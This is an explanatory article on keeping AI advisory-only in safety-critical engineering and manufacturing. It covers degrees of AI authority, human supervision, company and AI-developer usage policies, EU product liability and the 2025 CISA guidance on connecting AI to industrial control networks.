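# Advisory-only AI in safety-critical engineering and manufacturing: human supervision and limits on autonomous control

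## What it means to limit AI to an advisory role

An advisory-only artificial intelligence (AI) system gives engineers or plant operators information and recommendations, but a person must act on them before anything in the plant or the design changes. In closed-loop control, by contrast, a system measures a process and adjusts it without a person approving each adjustment. Industrial firms and some regulators limit AI to an advisory role where a wrong action could injure someone, wreck equipment or let a defective part reach a customer.

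Some companies treat the limit as temporary. Evonik, a German chemical manufacturer, is working with Siemens to add AI functions to existing plant controls. Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* quotes Evonik's digital chief as saying that new functions start "in observe/advisory modes" and later move to closed-loop action inside safety boundaries. Elsewhere, the limit is a standing rule. In either case, what the limit prevents depends on how the plant's controls are connected.

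### From sensor to plant-wide software

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures a physical property such as temperature and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, makes the correction, and the sensor measures again. The cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes and repeats for as long as the process runs.

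On a factory line the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs the control program of a machine or line. Operators watch the process on a screen and change setpoints there, while engineers alter the control program from a separate workstation. A large plant adds a supervisory layer, often a distributed control system (DCS), which sends setpoints to many local controllers and collects their readings. Above that layer are two site-wide systems, a historian that stores past measurements and a manufacturing execution system that manages production. The company's business network is at the top.

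Loops can also be nested, with one loop supplying the setpoint of another, so software that changes only a setpoint can still move a valve several layers below it. Write access is permission to change a setpoint, a control program or a machine state. A program that only reads a copy of the historian's data does not have write access.

According to *Functional safety*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), engineers normally design ordinary control systems to maximise production rather than to prevent accidents, and accidents often begin when these systems fail. Hazardous plants therefore add a protection system with its own sensors, logic and valves, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. HSE's *Control systems* divides the protective devices into trips, which act once the process has left its safe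 limits, and interlocks, which block dangerous commands from an operator or the control system. Each protective task, such as stopping a press when a guard opens, is a safety function, which means that it reduces a risk and that its failure would increase that risk.

The protection system should be separate from the controller so that one broken sensor can't disable both. If they share a thermometer that sticks at a low reading, the controller adds heat and the protection system does nothing, because both receive the same false reading. Wisconsin DSPS's *High and Operating Temperature Limit Switch* describes a rule that addresses this problem. An automatically fired hot-water boiler must have one control that shuts off the fuel at the operating temperature and a separate high-limit switch with its own sensing element.

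NIST notes that protection systems were once physically and logically separate from all other systems, but that some modern designs let them communicate with ordinary control systems. A plant with such a link has to make sure that any write access it gives an AI does not extend through the link to the protection system.

### Automation and AI

None of the equipment above needs AI. The US aviation regulator, in FAA's *Automation* (2003), defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out, and a thermostat meets that definition. Factories have run closed loops on fixed logic for decades. A common form is the proportional-integral-derivative controller, which calculates its correction *u* from the error *e*, the gap between setpoint and measurement:

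*u*(t) = K₁·*e*(t) + K₂·∫*e*(t)dt + K₃·d*e*(t)/dt

The three terms of a PID controller respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. An engineer chooses the constant for each term, can work out on paper how the loop will behave, and can trace a bad correction back to the constant or reading that caused it.

A machine-learning model learns from data how to turn inputs into outputs, without anyone writing down the relationship between them. It may perform well on familiar material but go wrong on material unlike its training data. A static model, whose parameters stay fixed during use, at least lets a plant test the same version that it will run. A large language model (LLM), trained on text to generate text or code, is harder to test because its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. *The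 6 levels of industrial autonomy*, an article in the trade magazine Control Design, describes autonomous control as responding, within a bounded domain, to situations that the designers did not program or anticipate. That ability makes autonomous control attractive, but it also means that engineers can no longer cover every situation with the older method of listing each condition and testing the response to it.

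Advisory rules are therefore aimed at learned and generative systems, not at simple automatic controls such as thermostats, but they need careful wording. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies, classifies ladder logic, a standard way of programming PLCs, as AI that does not use machine learning. The guidance then concentrates on machine learning, LLMs and AI agents (software that can start actions on its own). If a company copied the broad definition into a ban on "control by AI", the ban as written would also cover its PLCs.

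### Five degrees of authority

Human factors researchers have long graded automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Industry also has its own scales. The consultancy ARC Advisory Group grades the plant as a whole, so basic control systems already put a site at Level 2, according to the summary in Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* An advisory rule needs a narrower scale that measures only the AI's authority, and five degrees are enough: information, recommendation, action after approval, bounded closed-loop control and unsupervised control.

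An invented example can illustrate all five. A gas-fired furnace heats steel gears before they drop into an oil bath that hardens them. A programmable logic controller (PLC) holds the furnace air at a setpoint of 850 °C. The furnace thermometer measures the temperature of the air, not the inside of the gears, so the company installs an AI that estimates the gears' internal temperature from infrared images, the heating record and the weight of the load.

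At the information level, the AI displays its estimate, such as a gear temperature of 838 °C, and the operator decides whether it matters and what to do about it. Honeywell's software works this way at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery, where it predicted possible alarms up to ten minutes ahead, according to *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026). Ford writes for Honeywell and does not give the number of false predictions, so it is hard to judge how useful the warnings are.

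At the recommendation level, the AI also displays a proposal to raise the setpoint to 862 °C. If the operator agrees, they type the number into the control screen. The AI still has no connection that would let it change the furnace, and if someone unplugged the AI, the PLC would keep holding 850 °C.

Action after approval looks almost the same to the operator, who presses "accept" instead of typing the value, but the software now has write access and sends 862 °C to the PLC itself. Engineers call this arrangement human in the loop because a person must approve the action before it takes effect. However, the approval is now a condition inside a program, so a programming error, a stolen password or an "accept all" setting could send a value that nobody had looked at. This degree still counts as advisory under a rule that requires a person's decision before every change, but a rule that denies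 AI all write access allows nothing beyond recommendation.

Under bounded closed-loop control, the AI changes the setpoint every minute without human approval. Fixed logic in the PLC keeps the value between 840 and 865 °C and rejects any step larger than 2 °C. A separate limiter with its own sensor shuts off the gas at 900 °C. *Temperature measurement*, by the instrument maker JUMO, explains that a safety limiter does not restart by itself because authorised staff must first find the cause of the excess temperature and then reset the device by hand. These limits prevent a fire but do much less to protect the gears, because an AI that holds the furnace at 841 °C when a load needs 860 °C stays within every limit and may still produce soft steel.

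Under unsupervised control, the AI sets whatever temperature it calculates, with no outside limits and no person watching, so nobody notices an error until the gears fail inspection or a fire starts. A furnace built to NFPA 86, the US fire-protection standard for ovens and furnaces, would still have some outside limits. According to the testing company Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2019), which lists changes in the 2019 edition, the sensors and shutoff devices of every safety function must be independent of the ones used for operation. A heated oil bath needs an over-temperature controller separate from its ordinary one, set at least 28 °C below the flash point of the oil. The standard also restricts write access to the safety logic in a PLC, for people as well as software.

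Real projects do not always fit into one degree. In June 2026, Honeywell presented Experion Cognition, a control system that makes operating decisions itself, in a live trial at Borouge's petrochemical site in Abu Dhabi (Indian Chemical News, *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward “autonomous control rooms”*, 2026). Ford says that the AI agent there found and corrected abnormal situations "with minimal operator oversight". He argues for clear limits on authority in general but does not describe the ones at Borouge, so outsiders cannot tell how limited the system's control was.

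### Advice in design, testing and production

The furnace example comes from production, where the AI advises by proposing setpoints. In design and testing, there may be no machine to control, and the equivalent of write access is the authority to release a drawing or sign a test record. Two more invented examples show the difference.

In design, an AI might propose the geometry for a lighter bracket. Its role is advisory if an engineer then checks the loads, runs an independent stress calculation, checks whether the workshop can make the part, and decides whether to release the drawing. If the AI could replace the approved file in the company's drawing system, its role would no longer be only advisory, because it could change the design without controlling any physical equipment.

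In testing, an AI might suggest an extra fatigue test at low temperature, or flag one result out of two hundred as suspicious. The suggestion is easy to keep advisory, since somebody has to book the test. Flagging is harder to keep advisory. If the engineer looks at the flagged result and signs off the other 199 unread, the AI has in effect passed them. To limit the AI to advice, a company must also have someone check a sample of the unflagged results.

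For production, CISA recommends that operators and engineers feed the output of passive AI systems into the plant's existing change management process, the recorded procedure for proposing, reviewing, approving and testing changes. This process suits a new maintenance interval but is slow for a setpoint that needs to change within the hour. Plants commonly let operators make small changes within a set range on their own authority.

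### Who counts as a qualified supervisor

Limiting AI to an advisory role relies on a qualified supervisor, meaning someone with the training, authority and time to judge an AI output and to reject it or stop the process.

Training has to include a way to check the AI's output without relying on the AI. CISA gives the example of teaching staff to compare AI output with other sensors or their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong. At the furnace, staff could use a handheld thermometer and a table of heating times for each load weight. For people who work on protection systems, HSE points to the existing competence requirements in BS EN 61511, the process-industry standard. For independence, NFPA 86 has "another qualified individual" validate safety software after its designer has finished.

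Authority means that the operator may refuse the 862 °C, or shut the furnace down and lose the load, without first asking a manager responsible for output. Time is the element a procedure most easily leaves out. NIST observes that some processes need faster or more consistent responses than people can give. Even a well-trained person cannot effectively check a decision that takes effect in half a second.

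Supervision takes several forms, and a rule that only requires "human oversight" does not specify which one it means. Under continuous supervision, a person watches the process while the AI acts and can step in at any moment. This suits bounded closed-loop control, but CISA warns that where AI directly influences control, problems can grow before operators notice them. If a person must approve each action, they can stop a bad change before it happens, provided they really examine it. Under periodic review, a person reads the logs every week or month. This can reveal that the furnace AI has grown less accurate since the company changed its steel supplier, but too late to save the gears already made.

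HSE's figures for operator response can be used to estimate how much protection a human check adds. For a safety function that depends on an operator responding, HSE gives a typical failure rate of one in ten in a well-designed system, and no better than one in a hundred with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Suppose the furnace AI makes 100 recommendations a day and one in a thousand is dangerous. A dangerous one then appears about every ten days, and an operator who misses one in ten lets one through about every hundred days. This estimate is rough and probably overstates the operator's reliability, because HSE's figure is for taking the correct action when the plant requires it, not for spotting one bad number in a long run of good ones. It also assumes that the AI's and the operator's errors are independent, but a misleading sensor could cause both to make a mistake.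 For this reason, the limiter that cuts the gas stays in place whoever approves the setpoint.

### What a rule can restrict

"Advisory only" can refer to rules that have little in common. A rule can restrict the type of model, the model's function, or its write access.

A restriction on model type might exclude LLMs, or models that keep learning during use, and allow static ones. A restriction on function depends on what the AI is used for. Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing* contrasts an AI that predicts a bearing failure for an engineer to review with a camera system that stops or slows a robot when a person enters its area. Both may use equally advanced models, but only the camera system contributes to a safety function. A restriction on write access depends only on whether the AI can change a setpoint, a program or a machine state.

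Each of these limits leaves a gap on its own. If the furnace company bans only LLMs, a static image model may still run the furnace all night. If it bans AI only from safety functions, the AI may still change the setpoint as long as the gas limiter stays conventional, leaving inspection as the last check for soft gears. A ban on write access alone closes both gaps, but an operator whose limiter has just tripped may still ask an LLM whether the limiter is safe to reset, and the answer may settle a safety question even though the LLM cannot control the furnace. CISA covers that case by combining model type with function. It advises that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. It treats control separately, asking plants to limit active control by AI where no human is in the loop.

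## Company policies, supplier terms and liability

Limits on a company's use of AI come from its own policies for staff and products and from its AI suppliers' terms of sale. Few industrial groups have published a rule on when an AI may control a machine, and their published AI policies mostly state principles. Suppliers' terms tend to be more specific because they help determine who bears the loss when a customer relies on a wrong output.

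### Published policies of industrial groups

The German engineering group Bosch published an AI code in February 2020, before the EU had binding rules on AI. Bosch wants humans to keep control over any decision that AI makes in the products it develops, and describes three ways of arranging this. The first, which it calls human-in-command, is advisory use, where the AI is purely an aid, for example in helping people classify objects. The other two let the AI decide, either with a person able to override it or within parameters that engineers set during development. The code therefore allows an advisory role but does not require it. Bosch had commercial reasons to allow more than advisory use. According to RCR Wireless' *Humans should be arbiters of AI decisions* (2020), Bosch planned that by 2025 every product from its 270 factories would contain AI or be developed or made with its help.

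Continental's *Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* covers AI in the German tyre maker's own manufacturing as well as in its products. Executives who develop or adopt a system become its "AI Owners". They should make sure that a human is accountable for the system, that people can change its behaviour to prevent harm, and that someone monitors and periodically reviews it. Fully or partly autonomous robots need safeguards against uncontrolled behaviour. The owners need only consider how to log the AI's actions and keep the logs. The guidelines are non-binding, do not forbid any form of machine control and set no penalties. An executive could let an AI run a production line and still follow them if the safeguards, testing and monitoring were in place.

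OMRON, a Japanese maker of industrial automation equipment, has a policy covering the AI it develops and uses. The company commits to preventing wrong AI outputs from harming people, property or the environment, and to disclosing serious problems such as accidents as soon as reasonably possible. It also promises to set internal rules on development and deployment, and to monitor and audit how well staff follow them. The public policy does not ban autonomous control, name a supervisor or set a penalty, so any limits OMRON places on AI control of machines are in those internal rules.

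The company's European business discusses control more openly. OMRON's *AI in industrial automation* (2026) describes AI that first detects problems, then recommends responses, and acts by itself only in areas where operators have come to trust it. If the model changes, that trust has to be established again. OMRON sells automation and gives no figure for how good the AI's record must be before it can act by itself. But its point about model changes is sound, because a plant's experience with one version is weak evidence about the next.

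A plant's internal procedures can be much more detailed than a published code. *Artificial intelligence-based system for product inspection in manufacturing (ID3)*, from the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), draws on interviews with staff at a German factory that makes circuit breakers and industrial switches. When the factory introduces a new AI system, it first forms a project team that includes workers, a works council officer and a data protection officer. Simulations, a safety assessment and acceptance tests follow. Occupational safety officers are responsible for compliance with standards, and operators attend the safety check and can veto the system. Every system has an emergency stop.

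Even so, the factory's inspection AI makes some decisions that no person reviews. An older optical test flags possible soldering faults, and the AI uses X-ray images to estimate whether each flagged fault is real. Workers test the parts that the AI classes as probably faulty. Parts that it classes as probable false alarms get no further manual test. EU-OSHA categorises the system as assisting the worker, which is accurate for the first group. For the second group, the AI's estimate overrides the optical test, and if it mistakes a real fault for a false alarm, the part moves on unless a later check catches the fault.

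### Terms from industrial suppliers

DBR77, a Polish supplier of factory software, describes its AI as "assistive, not autonomous". Under its policy of 25 March 2026, qualified people must review AI outputs before a customer uses them for operational decisions, engineering or process changes, or safety-related actions (DBR77, 2026). Customers may not use the AI as the sole basis for machine control or safety control unless that use has its own validation, risk assessment and express contract.

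The term "sole basis" is open to interpretation. Suppose the furnace AI from the earlier example sends its setpoints straight to the PLC, which rejects anything outside a fixed range. The customer could claim that the range check is a second basis for control, so the AI is not the sole one. The review requirement makes that claim harder to sustain, because a qualified person must still look at an output before an operational decision. But if the operator has no information except the AI's own number, the AI remains the sole basis in practice, even when the review takes place.

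Most of the work falls on the customer, who must check the input data, the accuracy of the output and its suitability for the plant, and obtain any approvals. DBR77 reserves the right to change the mix of models in its products and does not promise in the policy to announce such changes. A customer that has validated one configuration therefore needs a contract clause that freezes it or requires notice of changes, because otherwise the validation may no longer apply to the system the plant runs.

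Siemens restricts its AI services by function and does not intend them for high-risk applications as defined in Article 6 of the EU AI Act, which include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Customers who plan such a use must promptly notify the company. This term does not limit AI to giving advice, because a program that optimises setpoints and has no safety function may fall outside the high-risk class. Under Siemens' *Generative AI Service Terms of Use*, users must independently verify information before acting on it, and Siemens disclaims liability for inaccuracies and omissions.

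### Terms from model developers

Many industrial AI products run on another company's large language model and are subject to that company's usage policy. The main model developers disagree on whether customers may connect the models to machinery.

Meta still prohibits uses of its Llama models related to the operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies or heavy machinery. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, in a copy that the software company Wind River publishes, includes this prohibition in a wider ban on activities that risk death or bodily harm. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, on Meta's developer site, contains the same prohibition. Neither policy makes an exception for uses in which a human approves each action. Read literally, the wording might stop an operator from asking Llama for advice about operating a press. Both policies cover only the Llama models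 they name, so a firm that uses one of Meta's newer Muse models has to check that model's terms.

Anthropic allows its Claude models to run industrial processes without human approval of each action, but its *Usage Policy* sets conditions. A qualified individual must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when the connection to Anthropic's services fails. Limits on temperature, pressure, force and similar quantities must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that does not depend on the model's output.

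The furnace's fixed setpoint range and separate gas limiter would already meet part of this standard. The company would also have to program a safe response to a lost connection and ensure that a qualified person could stop the furnace at any time during the night. These conditions would not apply if the operator approved each setpoint instead, because Anthropic exempts commands that a qualified person reviews before execution. It also exempts monitoring that involves no control.

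The same conditions apply to a model that arms, disarms or overrides safety systems such as emergency shutoffs. A plant could therefore meet Anthropic's conditions and still go against CISA's advice to keep LLMs out of safety decisions. Anthropic states that its requirements do not replace machinery or workplace safety law. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, a summary by a third-party monitor, gives 12 November 2026 as the effective date. Factories had less to comply with under the earlier version described in Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, because its high-risk requirements covered consumer-facing outputs and not dealings between businesses.

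OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, prohibit automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include critical infrastructure and product safety components, and high-stakes actions include any step that materially affects a person's safety. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) had referred to high-stakes "decisions", so the new wording applies more clearly to an AI agent that operates equipment. OpenAI does not specify whether the review must come before the action or what the reviewer must know. A manager who reviews the logs once a week could arguably satisfy the rule, even though the review could come too late to prevent an injury.

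A user who breaches a developer's usage policy can lose access to the model. OpenAI may withdraw access or impose other penalties, and users can appeal. Anthropic may issue a warning, or limit, suspend or terminate access. Both companies first have to notice the breach, and they may not know from the text passing through their services that the model is connected to a press or a furnace. Meta has even less information when a company runs a downloaded Llama model on its own computers, and Meta asks people to report violations.

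Developers have also disclosed little about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. These policies are part of a contract or licence, so a developer can act on a breach, but they do not physically prevent one. A plant should therefore not count them among its safeguards against accidents.

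### An approval step inside a product

HighByte, a maker of factory data software, lets customers choose how much autonomy to give the AI agent in version 4.4 of its Intelligence Hub. The agent helps to configure data pipelines, which collect readings from plant systems, organise them and pass them to other software. IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?* describes a slider with three modes: fully manual, AI-assisted and fully autonomous. Customers use the AI-assisted mode in production today. In this mode, the agent proposes changes that cover about 80 per cent of the configuration work, and the operator accepts or rejects each one.

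The autonomous mode exists, but HighByte's chief technology officer, Aron Semle, said of it, "I don't think we're totally ready for it." The article, which draws on interviews with Semle and a HighByte co-founder, gives inconsistency as the reason. It argues that an LLM asked the same question a thousand times will give at least one answer that is different and probably wrong, a serious problem in a tightly regulated industry such as pharmaceuticals. The figure is an illustration, not a measured error rate. Consistency alone would not be enough, because a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

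The slider controls pipelines, not machines, but a bad pipeline can still cause harm. If the agent labelled one furnace's readings as another's, no valve would move, but the operator and any other AI using the data would get the wrong temperature. The operator's review is supposed to catch this.

HighByte sponsored the article, which does not report how many proposals operators rejected or how many errors they missed. A buyer would need those numbers to judge the review step. The article's evidence concerns speed. Alcon, an eye care company, reportedly set up predictive maintenance and quality monitoring across a contact lens plant in under a month, compared with an estimated year by traditional methods. Engineers at the drug maker Bayer added a restriction that does not depend on human attention. Their AI agent can make only certain queries of past production data and cannot see anything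 else. This is the same kind of safeguard as the network permissions that keep an AI away from a plant's controls.

### Whether human approval shifts liability

Firms seldom publish their reasons for keeping a person in charge, but there are several legal ones. Kuntz (2026), in *Who's Liable When Industrial AI Agents Go Wrong?*, argues that the business is responsible for a bad outcome because technology cannot be held responsible. He recommends that every AI agent have a named owner and that a human approve any action that affects operations or safety. He would not let generative AI control equipment at all. Kuntz is an executive at Augmentir, whose agents guide frontline workers, so that last rule would probably do little harm to his company's business. His point about responsibility holds regardless of his commercial interest, because an injured person can sue a company but not a model.

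The EU is about to extend that responsibility for software. Directive 2024/2853 on defective products applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left the status of software unclear. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it is installed on a machine or runs over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Courts assessing a defect must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale.

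Suppose the furnace operator accepts a setpoint from the AI that is too low, the gears come out soft, and one of them breaks in a car and injures the driver. The gear is just as defective whether the AI or the operator chose the temperature. The driver does not have to show whose mistake it was, so the gear manufacturer cannot use the operator's approval as a defense.

In a second case, a wrong recommendation leads to a fire that burns a worker. If the software was defective, the worker may have a claim against its supplier. Under the directive, the supplier's liability is not reduced if a third party, such as a colleague who pressed "accept", also contributed to the harm. It may be reduced if the injured worker was at fault, for example by approving the setpoint carelessly.

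The supplier can still argue that the approval, not the software, caused the fire, or that software sold with a clear instruction to check every output was not defective. The second argument is weaker if the supplier could foresee that busy operators would approve outputs without checking them, because courts must take reasonably foreseeable use into account. No court has yet applied the directive to a case like this, so it is uncertain how much weaker the argument would be.

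Contract terms cannot exclude this liability towards the injured person, so a disclaimer such as the one from Siemens matters mainly between companies. The directive does not cover a company's lost production or damage to property used only for professional purposes, so contract and national law decide who pays for the ruined gears and the burnt furnace. If the customer promised that qualified people would review every output, and its own operator accepted a bad one, the customer has a weak claim against the supplier and may have to bear the loss. The operator's approval is much less likely to leave an injured person without a claim.

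The employer also remains responsible. Since 1989, EU law has required employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to their work, and workers' own safety obligations do not reduce that responsibility. An employer that gives an operator four seconds to judge each recommendation will struggle to blame the operator for the result. Maintenance is especially difficult because outside contractors may work close to a machine whose AI-driven behaviour they have never seen. In design work, the engineer who signs off a drawing may also be personally responsible.

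Insurance probably encourages caution too, although the evidence is thinner. Insurers price cover largely on past losses, and a plant that has just put an AI in control of its furnace has no loss history under that arrangement. Depending on the country and the policy, the plant may also have to tell its insurer about the change. A log of approvals would help establish afterwards who saw which recommendation and when, but it could damage the company's case if it showed one person approving 300 changes in an hour.

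### The bottleneck objection

Approving every AI proposal takes a lot of time. If a furnace AI proposes a new setpoint every minute and the operator spends thirty seconds on each, reviewing the proposals for one furnace takes twelve hours a day. Ten furnaces would need fifteen people working eight-hour shifts and doing nothing else. With fewer people, either the proposals go out of date before anyone reviews them or the operators stop reading them properly.

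Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* describes two problems with requiring human approval of AI recommendations. In the first, an AI works overnight and by morning has produced a long queue of recommendations that cannot take effect until somebody approves them. In the second, employees have approved hundreds of accurate recommendations and no longer examine them closely. This second problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The article is an opinion piece and does not measure either problem, but experiments and accident investigations have examined automation bias.

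Manufacturing Today recommends making approval depend on the consequences of an error, how easily it could be reversed, and how uncertain the situation is. Routine actions go ahead within fixed limits, and people handle the exceptions. Rich Campagna of the security company Palo Alto Networks says that most of its customers begin by letting AI agents only recommend a security policy. Later, some may drop approval for one defined class of decisions and keep it for the rest. Most of the people quoted work for companies that sell automation or AI, and they stand to gain when customers remove approvals. Manufacturing Today also recommends that the AI automatically lose authority again when the data, the production conditions or the model's behaviour change, which would limit this gain.

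A company might let the AI change a furnace's setpoint by up to 2 °C at a time within the permitted range, but require it to refer larger changes to the operator and let only authorised staff reset the gas limiter. The operator might then see five proposals in a shift and have time to check each one against the table of heating times.

Sorting decisions in this way is difficult. The risk of an action can change from one hour to the next, as Manufacturing Today points out. Stopping a machine between two products may do no harm, but stopping it during a process that depends on timing could be disastrous. Small steps also add up. Ten permitted reductions of 2 °C would take the furnace from 860 to 840 °C without anyone's approval. The company would have to limit the total change as well as each step.

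If the software passes a decision to the operator only when the AI reports low confidence, the operator will not see decisions where the model is confident but wrong about an unfamiliar steel. It is safer to trigger human review using conditions that the plant can check without the model, such as a new steel supplier or conflicting readings from two sensors.

A company that adopts selective approval is also no longer advisory-only, because the small changes that bypass the operator are bounded closed-loop control. Kuntz would reject such changes by generative AI because he wants only deterministic, verifiable code to control equipment. Anthropic's terms would permit them as long as a qualified person could watch the furnace and stop it. With Llama, the company would first have to find out whether Meta counts an industrial furnace as heavy machinery.

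## Industrial control networks: the nine-agency guidance of 2025

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published guidance that concentrates on how to connect an AI to a plant, a subject on which company policies and supplier terms give few details. The partners were the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They wrote for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and water treatment works. A gear factory has the same kinds of controllers and networks, so most of the advice makes sense there too.

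The guidance is voluntary and overrides no law, so a plant can ignore it without penalty, although an insurer or a court might ask about it after an accident. Contributors included the oil company BP and five companies that sell security products and stand to gain from advice to monitor AI closely: Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks.

### Positions on safety and control

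The agencies' firmest statement is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their reason is that AI can hallucinate, or produce a plausible but false answer. "Safety" in the guidance always means functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. The statement would cover advice on resetting the furnace's gas limiter but not a summary of last month's repair notes. The full wording is "AI such as LLMs", and it is unclear which other models the agencies mean.

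The agencies are less strict about control. They say plants should "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and because an AI may respond too slowly. They do not prohibit such control, and elsewhere in the guidance they assume that some plants will use it. When an AI updates control logic, which goes further than moving a setpoint, they recommend building in points where a person steps in. A safety threshold, a reading from a second sensor or a change in the machine's state could trigger the intervention. A company that let an AI move its furnace setpoint between 840 and 865 °C, and called in an operator whenever a second thermometer disagreed, could reasonably claim to follow this advice.

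The advice on active control applies to write access for any type of model. In its announcement of the guidance, NSA (2025) asked more narrowly for a human in the loop for "critical decisions". Neither text defines a critical decision, so each plant has to draw up its own list.

Humans remain responsible for functional safety whatever role the AI has. A plant operator therefore needs to work out how the whole system could fail with the AI in it, add those failures to the plant's safety and incident procedures, and specify how staff can bypass or replace the AI. The agencies caution that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. They also note that current international AI standards are broadly aimed at business IT, so certification under one is weak evidence that a model is fit for a control room.

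### AI uses by network level

The agencies sort AI uses with the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into levels, from machines at the bottom to business systems at the top.

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
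| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one line or process | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as historians | Predicting maintenance needs and recommending actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | LLMs and AI agents that improve workflows, and analysis of data from the plant |

Predictive models typically run at Levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at Levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies do not fully explain this division, but several technical reasons are clear. A model that predicts bearing failure takes in numbers, such as vibration and temperature, and returns another number. Engineers can run it on years of past measurements and count its errors. It can also be small enough to run on the controller, which matters when a response is needed within a fraction of a second.

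An LLM usually runs on much larger computers, often in a supplier's cloud, and the agencies warn that a cloud connection can add delay as well as security risks. Its randomness also makes testing harder. On the business network, it can work with manuals, work orders and purchase records, and a ten-second delay does not put anyone in danger. A mistake there also has to pass through more systems and people before it reaches a machine.

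An AI's network level does not determine how much authority it has. A tiny model that balances loads inside a PLC at Level 1 is part of closed-loop control, even though it is not an LLM. An LLM at Level 4 is advisory only if the plant network blocks its commands.

A plant can also acquire AI at Level 1 by accident, because some new industrial devices have it built in. The agencies therefore recommend contracts that make suppliers disclose AI features and that set out when the operator can switch them off. Suppliers should also tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. DBR77's policy reserves the right to change the models in its products, which shows why a customer would want such terms in writing.

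### One maintenance recommendation, step by step

The guidance includes a fictional business case for an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The owner wants to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The only risk in the example is that staff replace equipment too early. A missed failure would usually cost more, so a real assessment would have to include that risk.

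In a separate example, the agencies describe how to monitor a predictive maintenance system with read-only access to plant data. Such a system might predict that a generator bearing will fail within 30 days and recommend replacing it. The agencies' recommendations elsewhere in the guidance cover the remaining steps.

The bearing's vibration and temperature readings have to reach the AI. The agencies prefer that the plant push this data out to a separate system rather than give the AI a permanent connection into the plant network. If the AI fetched the readings, the plant's firewall would have to accept requests from outside, and an intruder who took over the AI could use the same opening. When the plant sends the data, the firewall can refuse all incoming requests.

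The agencies recommend that data continuing to the business network move one way, through a staging area that the plant audits. Some plants enforce this with a data diode, which has a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other, so no command can travel back even if the software is faulty. The exported copy still needs protection because process readings can reveal how a plant operates. A bearing model doesn't need network diagrams or control logic, which are even more useful to an attacker.

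With read-only access, the AI can use the exported readings but cannot alter those readings, setpoints or control programs. A faulty model therefore cannot move the machine. Because the AI cannot overwrite old measurements, an engineer investigating a bad prediction can still check the original readings.

Before anyone acts on the prediction, a statistical check compares it with earlier ones. The agencies suggest statistical process control, a long-established factory method that sets limits around a value's normal variation, often three standard deviations from the average. If the AI normally predicts about 20 hours of generator downtime a month, with a standard deviation of 4 hours, the limits are 8 and 32 hours, and a prediction of 300 hours would trigger a warning.

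A prediction outside the normal range could come from a broken sensor, tampering, or a model that has become less accurate since the plant changed its operations. But the generator may also be about to fail, so the check should refer the prediction to a person instead of deleting it. The check would not catch a wrong prediction of 25 hours, which is within the normal range.

The agencies prefer that plants show the AI's performance and any anomalies on the operators' existing screens. Operators can then compare a prediction with the live vibration reading without having to remember to open a separate program. However, these screens are usually inside the plant network, so displaying the AI's output on them means letting some data back in. The agencies do not resolve this difficulty. A plant could use a separate display with no link to the controls, or an intermediate server that accepts only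 a machine number, a date and a probability.

The recommendation then goes through change management. A planner records the proposed replacement, a maintenance engineer checks the vibration with a handheld instrument, and the operations team decides when the generator can stop. After the repair, someone tests the machine before it returns to service. This lets staff consider facts that the AI does not have. For example, the standby generator may be disassembled, so stopping the main one would cut power to the site.

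The system logs the time, inputs and output of each prediction under an account that only the AI uses. If the AI used an engineer's account, investigators could not tell from the log whether the engineer or the AI had opened a work order. A separate account also lets the plant cut off the AI without locking out the engineer. To reconstruct a failure, investigators would also need to know which version of the model was running and what the operator decided. EU machinery law sets separate logging requirements.

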